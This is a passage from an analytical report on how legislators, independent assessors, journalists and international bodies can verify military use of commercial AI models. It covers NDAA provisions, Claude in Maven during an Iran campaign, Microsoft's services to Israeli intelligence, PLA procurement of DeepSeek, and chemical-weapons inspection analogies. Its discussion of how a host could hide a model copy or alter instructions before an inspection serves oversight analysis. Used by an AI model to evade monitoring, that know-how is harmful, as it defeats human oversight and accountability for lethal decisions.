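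### What Congress has passed

The defense act for fiscal 2026 already sets several requirements, including a framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*. Section 6602 requires the heads of the intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" the AI they buy or build, including whether it is safe and lawful, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains.

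These provisions should produce documents that a committee or an inspector general can request. But the agencies evaluate themselves, and the provisions don't give developers or independent auditors access to the results.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

The dispute with Anthropic prompted a burst of new bills, including the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). None of the stand-alone bills appears to have passed. They mattered mainly as drafts for the annual defense bill, which Congress has enacted every year for decades.

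The Senate committee approved its version on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the text's limits on surveillance. Giovanni Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* summarizes the text for an advocacy group that supports the measures. PolicyRisk's summary adds contracting details, which are less certain because software wrote it.

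| Proposal in the Senate draft | Described by | What it could help verify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | Arms Control Association | Role | Whether Maven is a covered system |
| A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Arms Control Association | Configuration and role | Incidents that nobody recognizes or reports |
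| Pentagon review and verification of AI models | Rocco | Identity | Whether the reviewed model is the one running |
| A ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the US | Bloomberg Law | Use | Who would detect a violation |
| An AI "bill of materials" from contractors, with updates within 48 hours | PolicyRisk | Identity | Which of several listed models answered a request |
| Security approval files in a form that computers can read | PolicyRisk | Configuration | Changes made after approval |

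The requirement to record target selection would help most in an investigation like the one into Minab, but its value depends on which weapons the rule covers. If it covers only weapons that can attack without further human input, the Pentagon could say that Maven merely recommends targets, and so keep no extra records. Another bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", this definition might cover software that only identifies targets, although the Pentagon could still argue that Maven isn't a weapon system.

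The word "logic" also needs a practical meaning. An engineer can write down the formula a missile uses to choose between two radar signals, but nobody can do the same for a language model with billions of weights. The model can explain its answer if asked, but that explanation may not match how it arrived at the answer. If the military instead kept the full exchange and the exact model version, an investigator could rerun the request, several times if necessary, and see whether the model repeated a mistake.

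The incident repository would be useful for near misses, which rarely become public. If an analyst catches a model labeling a clinic as a barracks and the office reports the error, other commands can check for the same fault. But an office might prefer to blame an outdated database, as some accounts of Minab do, and decide that no AI incident occurred, so the rule would have to cover errors in the whole system, including the data.

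On surveillance, the proposed ban sounds broad in Bloomberg Law's summary, but the Arms Control Association found the Senate text less specific than rival proposals from other Democrats. Without logs or an inspector, a violation of the ban could go unnoticed, as could a violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

The House and the White House were more concerned with speed. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for deploying AI models quickly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. Rocco says the committee's draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. In a June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to revise its directive on those weapons within 90 days. An amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would have written the existing 2023 directive into law, so that the Pentagon couldn't remove its protections on its own. This could also have strengthened OpenAI's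 contractual limit on autonomous weapons, which depends on such rules.

The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure these systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A cut that large would make it hard for the office to test many more systems.

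Some of the senators who wrote the oversight provisions voted against the bill that contained them. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) takes credit for the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" but objects to the bill's $1.15 trillion budget and its silence on the Iran war. Kelly also voted no. Both senators had worked to include the AI provisions, so their votes are weak evidence about support for those provisions.

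None of the Senate draft's AI provisions had become law by December 8, 2026. The House passed its own defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's 50–46 vote to open debate on its version fell short of the 60 votes needed. Negotiators then worked on a compromise, and a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Provisions often disappear at this stage. *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reported the same day that negotiators had removed plans to integrate the US and Israeli militaries more closely and share more intelligence. A committee draft is therefore poor evidence of what the Pentagon will have to record.

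### Independent assessors

AI companies have recently begun to let independent assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

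Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to measure. Palantir is not one of the six, though it probably holds the most useful records of how officers use these models.

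There is no public evidence that any of these assessors can examine a classified deployment. An assessor with the same access as an Anthropic employee would not see military users' prompts. METR could still check how Anthropic trained its models for national security customers and which weights it delivered, if METR's agreement covers those models. Those checks would address part of the Pentagon's worry about hidden faults. OpenAI's assessors might learn more from the classifiers the company says it runs, but only if the agreed scope includes its military work.

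The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

Assessors would need clearances to read military records, and their organizations would probably need facility clearances, which a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, and an audit firm could wait as long, though a Secret clearance might come sooner. The assessors would also need a written assignment to establish their need to know.

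Inspectors, legislators and auditors would have to examine the integrator and the host as well as the developer. An assessor with access only to OpenAI could not tell whether a Maven user had switched to Grok for a particular request.

Publication is harder to arrange because the government would insist on removing secrets from any report. It could have a fixed period to do so, perhaps 60 days, and the full version could go to the armed services and intelligence committees at the same time. Members could then see whether the Pentagon had removed operational details or merely an embarrassing finding. The public version should at least state which kinds of records the assessors requested and whether they received them.

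The quickest solution may be for the Pentagon's inspector general to hire technical assessors as consultants. The inspector general already has a legal right to the records, and an organization like METR has the skills to test a model. The assessors would work for an office that doesn't buy or sell AI systems, although the defense secretary could still block a sensitive inquiry.

Canada has a permanent review body with broader access. Its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which Parliament created in 2019, can examine national security and intelligence work across the government, including in the armed forces. The agency decides what it needs to see and is entitled to classified information from the departments it reviews, except for cabinet confidences. It sends classified reports to ministers and publishes unclassified versions. Its recommendations aren't binding, and its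 mandate doesn't cover military operations in general. It could investigate how an intelligence unit used a model to assess a building, but it might not be able to follow that assessment to the officers planning a strike.

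## What journalists and researchers have learned from outside

By late October 2026, none of the American bodies that can demand Maven's records had published a finding on AI's role in the Minab strike. Most of what the public knows about military use of commercial AI comes from journalists and researchers, who can't demand records and rely on leaks, interviews, and documents that governments and companies publish for other reasons. They have learned the most about Microsoft's services to the Israeli military, less about the use of Claude in the war on Iran, and the least about the Chinese military's use of models that anyone can download.

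### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The Israeli military rents storage and computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and buys access to OpenAI's models through it. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, traced this business's growth using internal company data. In March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The article doesn't give the starting figure, which may have been tiny, so the multiple doesn't show how heavily the military was using the models. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

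The data showed heavy use of OpenAI models and of transcription and translation tools, but did not identify the models. An Israeli intelligence officer said the military compiled intercepted calls, texts and audio messages in Azure, transcribed and translated them, and could cross-check the results against its own targeting systems. One officer had also seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the article does not link those translations to a particular company's tool.

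Microsoft (2025) responded in May that its reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company also acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry does on other companies' clouds. The reviewers could therefore have missed a great deal, even if the statement was accurate.

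Much more specific allegations appeared on August 6. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure built for the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

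The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, which the reporters converted to roughly 200 million hours of audio. That conversion illustrates the scale but doesn't measure the number of recordings, because the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The Israeli military later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sold Azure services to the defense ministry, unless the military was distinguishing itself from the ministry, which signs its contracts.

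Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on September 25 it disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the article appeared, but the storage had begun in 2022, according to the Guardian.

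### Why Microsoft could act

Microsoft hosted the services it supplied. Cloud companies must measure storage and processing to bill for them, so their business records show which services a customer uses, how much and in which country. Investigators could use these records to confirm part of the story without opening any recordings. Microsoft could also switch off an account from its own offices.

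On an isolated military network, the customer controls the usage records and the ability to shut off the service. Anthropic controlled neither for Claude Gov, and Microsoft says it cannot see software on a customer's own machines. If Unit 8200 had kept the calls on its own servers, the same leak might have embarrassed Microsoft, but the company would have had no bills to check and no service to disable.

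Microsoft acted too late to stop the surveillance. A Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* describes contract protections that make it hard for other cloud providers to cut off the Israeli government. Amazon might therefore have the same technical means as Microsoft to cut off service, but much less freedom to use them.

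Employees close to the work may not have told headquarters what they knew. According to one leaked document, Microsoft engineers dealt with Unit 8200 daily, and an intelligence source said the company's Israeli executives could easily guess what the audio files were. Microsoft said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* reports that the internal inquiry examined conflicting loyalties among Israeli staff, and that several employees managing the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists there.

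This weakens the case for relying on cleared staff, as OpenAI proposes to do in its Pentagon agreement. An employee may understand exactly what a customer is doing but feel loyal to that customer. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, Microsoft promises a review of how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It also describes a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, though a secrecy law could still stop a cleared employee from using it.

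The final findings matched those of September, and neither Microsoft nor Covington examined the ministry's data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the report therefore leaves open what data the military stored and how it used that data in operations. Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that Microsoft hadn't disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

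Use is the best established of the four things to verify. Leaked documents, intelligence sources and Microsoft's records indicate large-scale storage and AI processing of military data. There is less evidence about configuration, but it includes the separate area in Azure and the link to Israeli targeting systems. Nobody outside has identified the exact OpenAI models. The claim about airstrikes, which concerns role, comes from insiders, and Microsoft's investigation neither confirmed nor refuted it.

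### Claude in the Iran campaign

Reporters connected Claude to the Iran war within days. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* relied on three unnamed people familiar with Maven. Two of them said Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. According to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, the Pentagon did not respond to questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

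Named officials confirmed much less. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, saying on March 11 that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He doesn't mention Claude or Maven in the quoted remarks. The Pentagon's chief AI officer and Emil Michael discussed moving the Iran operations and Maven off Anthropic's products, which makes it nearly certain that Claude was present but doesn't establish which version ran or what it did.

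The Post's account also changed as other outlets repeated it. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted the article's opening, which said that the military had used its most advanced AI yet to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure counted the targets struck, while the Post's sources said Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets. Somebody probably merged the two statements, which would explain why The Decoder attributed 1,000 targets to Claude. A reader who found the figure on several websites might think that several reporters had confirmed it.

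A second Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer on March 11, cited five unnamed people who said that both the US and Israeli militaries were using Maven, and that Claude partly powered the American version. That is more than the three sources in the first story, but some of them may be the same people. They also described the system as a whole, and even a daily user of Maven may not know whether a suggestion came from Claude, a computer-vision model or an old database.

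Defense One considers Claude an add-on partly because Maven's functions for combining data and assessing bomb damage predate language models. Maven could therefore have produced targets without Claude, but it may not have done so in February 2026, because an optional tool can still become part of how people work. The Journal's list of tasks doesn't settle the question either, since "target identification" could mean picking a building from an image or retrieving a file about one that an analyst had picked years earlier.

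### What reporters found out about Minab

Outsiders learned the most about the school strike from evidence unrelated to AI. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings at the site. The Philadelphia Inquirer published an Associated Press reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), more than 120 days after the attack, when the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

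In September, nearly seven months after the strike, Bloomberg published the first detailed account of Maven's part in it. Its sources were people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes adds that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes the same investigation for a partisan newsletter. The title overstates the findings, since the article also cites outdated intelligence and the staff cuts as causes, and the Pentagon had published no conclusion. The article reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. It also reports that after the strike Palantir added a feature to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies, so Maven probably lacked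 that feature on February 28. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point than the former officials who told Semafor in March that humans were to blame, because Bloomberg's sources were part of the review, could see internal records and spoke after months of work. But they may have had motives of their own, such as exposing the staff cuts or shifting blame from officers to software. Both summaries of Bloomberg's work describe Maven as a whole, so Claude's contribution to the strike is still unknown.

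Bloomberg reported on October 15 that senior officials planned to hold back the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections. Two days earlier, Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for a release date.

### Chinese military use of open models

Anyone can run an open model without contacting its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a June 2024 Chinese research paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. The researchers, some of whom worked at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to build it. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) unauthorized. But Meta had no contract with the army, could not see its computers, and was not running a service that it could shut off.

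The paper is good evidence of which model ChatBIT was built on, because the researchers named it. But they did not say whether any military unit had adopted ChatBIT, and many research projects are never deployed, so the paper is weak evidence of military use.

By 2025 most of the attention had moved to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It released its R1 model that January under a license that allows any use, so a PLA unit that runs R1 isn't breaking a usage policy. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) examined notices on the PLA's procurement website, where military units advertise what they want to buy. Over six months, units explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of notices.

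The Jamestown Foundation, the Washington think tank that published the study, says the site carries about 25,000 notices a day. Even 90 DeepSeek notices in six months would be about one in 50,000. That share is too low to support a claim about how widely the PLA uses the model. It also doesn't prove that the PLA has little interest in DeepSeek, since most of the other notices presumably concern things like food, building work and spare parts.

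Reuters checked part of this evidence. It saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study (Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese defense ministry did not reply to Reuters' questions. The preference for DeepSeek is believable, though a procurement officer might name the most fashionable model to get a budget approved.

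Summaries of this research often go further than what the documents show. The Decoder wrote that Reuters' collection of papers, patents and procurement notices pointed to "widespread use of AI for battlefield automation". But a patent shows only that somebody claimed an invention, and a tender only that a unit wanted to buy something. For example, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A supplier would still have to win the contract, build the system, deliver it and get it to work before soldiers could use it.

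Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, 338 of which won at least two. Award notices are a good way to study who supplies the PLA, but these end just before DeepSeek released R1, so they reveal very little about DeepSeek's rise.

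Evidence that a model was delivered is rare. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found a Chinese defense contractor that claimed to have provided the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing public information. The contractor probably knows more about this than any foreign researcher, but it has a product to advertise. Corruption in Chinese military procurement is another reason for doubt, since a supplier may deliver a much simpler product than the contract describes.

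Public documents also leave out the most sensitive purchases. A unit that wants a model for nuclear planning is unlikely to advertise for it on a website that foreign analysts read. Researchers could therefore overestimate the PLA's use of DeepSeek for ordinary work and miss its most dangerous applications. None of these documents describes how a model's answer affected a military decision.

### What each kind of source can support

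| Source | What a researcher can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Named official | The government acknowledges what the official said | Anything left vague, such as which "AI tools" |
| Company's review of its own records | What the customer bought, how much and where | What the data contained and how the customer used it |
| Leaked documents | What people inside planned or recorded at the time | What the leaker left out, and whether the plans went ahead |
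| Unnamed insiders | People with apparent access describe a use | How much each of them saw, and how often it happened |
| Released contract | The terms in that version of the text | Whether both sides signed that version and obeyed it |
| Research paper or patent | Somebody built or proposed a system | Whether the military adopted it |
| Procurement request | A unit wanted a system | Whether anyone supplied it |
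| Contract award | The military chose a supplier | Delivery and actual use |
| Seller's claim | The seller says it delivered a product | Whether the buyer received it and uses it |

Combining sources helps when each fills a gap that another leaves. In the Microsoft case, leaked documents showed the amount of data, intelligence officers explained its purpose, and the company's records confirmed that it was stored in the Netherlands. Ten articles based on the same three unnamed people would have provided no more evidence than one. A researcher should therefore trace each claim to the first outlet that reported it and count the sources there.

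Leaks also depend on who has access and is willing to take a risk. Some Microsoft employees protested publicly against the company's work for Israel, and its documents passed through an ordinary corporate network. Far fewer people can read the records of a Secret network, and an American who leaks them can go to prison. A supplier that never appears in the news may simply have fewer unhappy employees or better security.

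Reporting has the most effect when somebody with better access follows it up. Microsoft's first review found no violation, but the company opened a second one after the Guardian supplied what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". In the American case, the Pentagon's inspector general could follow up Bloomberg's account in the same way. Nobody outside China has the power to check what researchers find about the PLA.

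## Why foreign governments and international bodies cannot inspect

A foreign government that wants to know what Claude did in the war on Iran is in much the same position as a journalist. It can ask questions and collect leaks, and it may have spies, but no treaty entitles it to any records from Maven. International rules on military AI give no one the power to inspect. They consist of a duty on states to review their own weapons, some UN resolutions, unfinished talks on autonomous weapons and a series of summit declarations.

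### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, has more than 170 member states. Article 36 requires a member that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, military lawyers ask engineers for test results and compare them with the rules. For a new missile, they might ask how often its sensor mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat.

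Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are legal, but they don't have to publish these reviews or show them to anyone. Only a minority have said publicly that they have a standing review procedure. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy, so its lawyers may have examined the Maven AI system, but foreign governments have no right to read what they wrote.

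A language model is also harder to review than a missile. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Article 36 applies only if it does, and a state then has to decide how large a change requires a new review. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT in Maven, or connecting another database, could alter which buildings the system recommends as targets, but lawyers could not review every change of settings.

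### UN resolutions and summits

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI since 2024. All 193 UN members can vote, but the resolutions are nonbinding recommendations. On December 1, 2025, less than three months before Israel and the United States began the war on Iran, the Assembly passed resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents, and Iran as one of five countries that abstained.

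The resolution asked little of states. It set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which nongovernmental organizations also attended. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls the talks the first such gathering under UN auspices. The agenda, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), begins with a session meant to give delegates a "shared baseline". UNODA says it then had to write a factual summary for the Assembly.

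The UN Secretary-General's report that delegates discussed, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarizes governments' submissions on the opportunities and risks. It is a useful record of their opinions, but a government that wanted to keep a deployment secret could leave it out of its submission.

On October 30, 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third resolution, again led by South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 votes. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The Assembly used firmer language in 2025, when it demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, but it created no means of checking that either.

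Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also take part (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, 2026). Each summit produced a statement of principles that governments could choose to sign. China endorsed the first statement but not the second. About a third of the countries at A Coruña signed that summit's statement, but the United States and China did not.

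A separate declaration, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments endorsed, comes closer to addressing verification. It calls for military AI whose data, design and documentation a state's own defense personnel can audit. Such audits would help an inspector general, but the declaration gives foreign governments no way to inspect.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that these efforts grew in both breadth and depth during 2025. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the Geneva talks could bring them together in one permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. A permanent forum would make it easier to question governments in public, but they could still decline to answer.

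### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, but it has no inspectors. Its 128 members include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

A CCW expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its report on September 4, 2026, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the contents to delegates the following week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed elements that included a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.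 He did not mention inspections. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

The group had earlier considered stronger language. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarizes a report, based on anonymous sources, that US and Russian diplomats used the last 15 hours of negotiations to remove a requirement for AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Austria's delegate partly corroborated this by complaining publicly that a few unnamed delegations had forced through last-minute deletions. The deleted words would have mattered to a verifier, because engineers can test reliability and the verifier could have asked a state for its error rates. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that even the remaining references to human judgment create no new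 legal standards.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2:00 a.m. on the final night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

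The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write that instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

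Accounts differ on who was responsible. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasizes Russia's opposition, while JURIST and Løvold also blame the United States. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since Løvold says Russia raised the objections in the last hours. But the United States had argued for voluntary norms throughout, so a binding text might well have failed even if Russia had not objected.

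Even a strong treaty might not have covered Maven. The UN definition that JURIST cites covers only weapons that act without human intervention, so the Pentagon could argue, as with the Senate draft, that people approve Maven's targets. An outsider would need to see how carefully people review the targets to judge whether their approval is real. Whether the treaty applied would therefore depend on facts that only an inspection could establish, and a state could refuse the inspection by saying the treaty didn't apply.

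### What stands in an inspector's way

International inspectors normally need the consent of the state they inspect. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike had no power to make Central Command open its computers. Additional Protocol I created a fact-finding commission for serious violations of the laws of war, but the commission can act only with the consent of the states involved, and neither the United States nor Iran has accepted its authority in advance. The UN Security Council can impose inspections, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them.

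Secrecy would remain an obstacle even if an international body had a mandate. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, includes a procedure for states that object to disclosing national security information. Such objections can be sincere, because a single request to a model might contain an informant's report, the resolution of a satellite image and the time of a planned attack. But a government can also use the same objection to hide an embarrassing mistake, and an outsider can't tell the difference without seeing the record.

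Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir have no duty to answer questions from foreign governments or international bodies, and an American company that handed over classified records without permission would be breaking the law. European regulators have considerable power over AI companies in the civilian market, but the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Even a cooperative developer might have little to share. Anthropic, for example, never saw the military's prompts.

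Arms inspectors have traditionally looked for things that are hard to hide or replace, such as missile silos. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The host could show inspectors an approved copy in one building while another copy ran elsewhere. Deleting the second copy would leave no evidence comparable to the chemical traces a nerve agent leaves. An administrator could also change a model's standing instructions before an inspection and restore them afterward.

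A general-purpose model is also hard to inspect because the same copy can run both permitted and disputed tasks. Chemical inspectors face a milder version of this problem. Factories make plastics with phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, but inspectors can compare the quantity on site with the amount the factory legitimately needs. Counting a model's requests doesn't provide a similar check, because ten requests about a target that turns out to be a school could matter more than ten thousand about fuel.

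### What allies learn about a shared platform

Allies have better access than other foreign governments, at least to systems they buy. In March 2025, NATO's communications agency completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System for the headquarters that commands the alliance's operations. NATO announced that the system included large language models but did not name them.

As a customer, NATO can ask Palantir which models its version contains and who may switch them. NATO's administrators should be able to see which databases the models can search, and its staff write the requests. NATO can therefore learn a good deal about how its version is configured and used and what role the models play, but it may know less about the exact weights. Claude Gov was made for US national security customers, so a NATO version that offered "Claude" could have contained a different model, and the Pentagon's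 test results would be of little use in judging it.

A NATO member's defense ministry, such as Norway's or Turkey's, would probably have to ask the alliance's staff for these details, unless one of its own officers worked with the system. It might also want to know whether the American dispute with Anthropic changed NATO's copy. Hegseth's removal order did not settle that question, because it covered the Pentagon's systems and NATO is a separate customer. Palantir may have replaced Claude for all its customers, or NATO's version may never have used it.

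NATO has its own copy of Maven, but that doesn't let it see into the American one. Suppose Norway sends US forces a report on ship movements on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. A model in the American system could combine the report with 30 others and produce a paragraph about a port. Unless the software carried Norway's restriction over to the new text, an officer reading the paragraph might not know about it, and Norway would have no way to find out.

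Allies have accepted limited access to American software before. Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 fighter, but the United States kept the aircraft's source code from its partners. Britain still obtained assurances that it could operate its aircraft independently. This suggests that NATO members could get commitments about how a platform works without seeing all of its contents.

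An ally can also stop supplying intelligence. In November 2025, Britain reportedly stopped sharing some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the US strikes on them illegal. Those strikes were public, so Britain knew what it was objecting to. Before an ally could object to how a model was used on a secret network, it would have to learn that its information had contributed to a strike.

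The most practical way to fix this is through a purchase contract. NATO could require notice within a few days of any change of model, a copy of the tests the new model passed, and a log showing whether restricted reports had left its system. Members could ask for the same notice when they connect their own intelligence to the American version, but the Pentagon would have to agree, and it has less reason to.

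### How inspectors enter a secret chemical site

In other fields, states have agreed to inspections of secret military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to declared sites, and any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, including a military base.

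The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council. The council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must begin recording vehicles that leave the site. It can't refuse the inspection, but it can dispute the site's boundary. If the two sides disagree, they have several days to negotiate, and the inspectors must get inside no later than 108 hours after reaching the country. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

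Inside, the two sides negotiate *managed access*, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If the host closes a room to the inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room contains nothing forbidden. It might let one inspector look through the door or allow a test of the air. The host also sees the draft report and can identify secret information that should not circulate.

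Several of these measures have a counterpart in a data center, but they work less well there.

| At a chemical site | In a data center | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The host records vehicles leaving | The host freezes its logs and records data leaving by cable or on drives | Someone can delete a file without moving anything |
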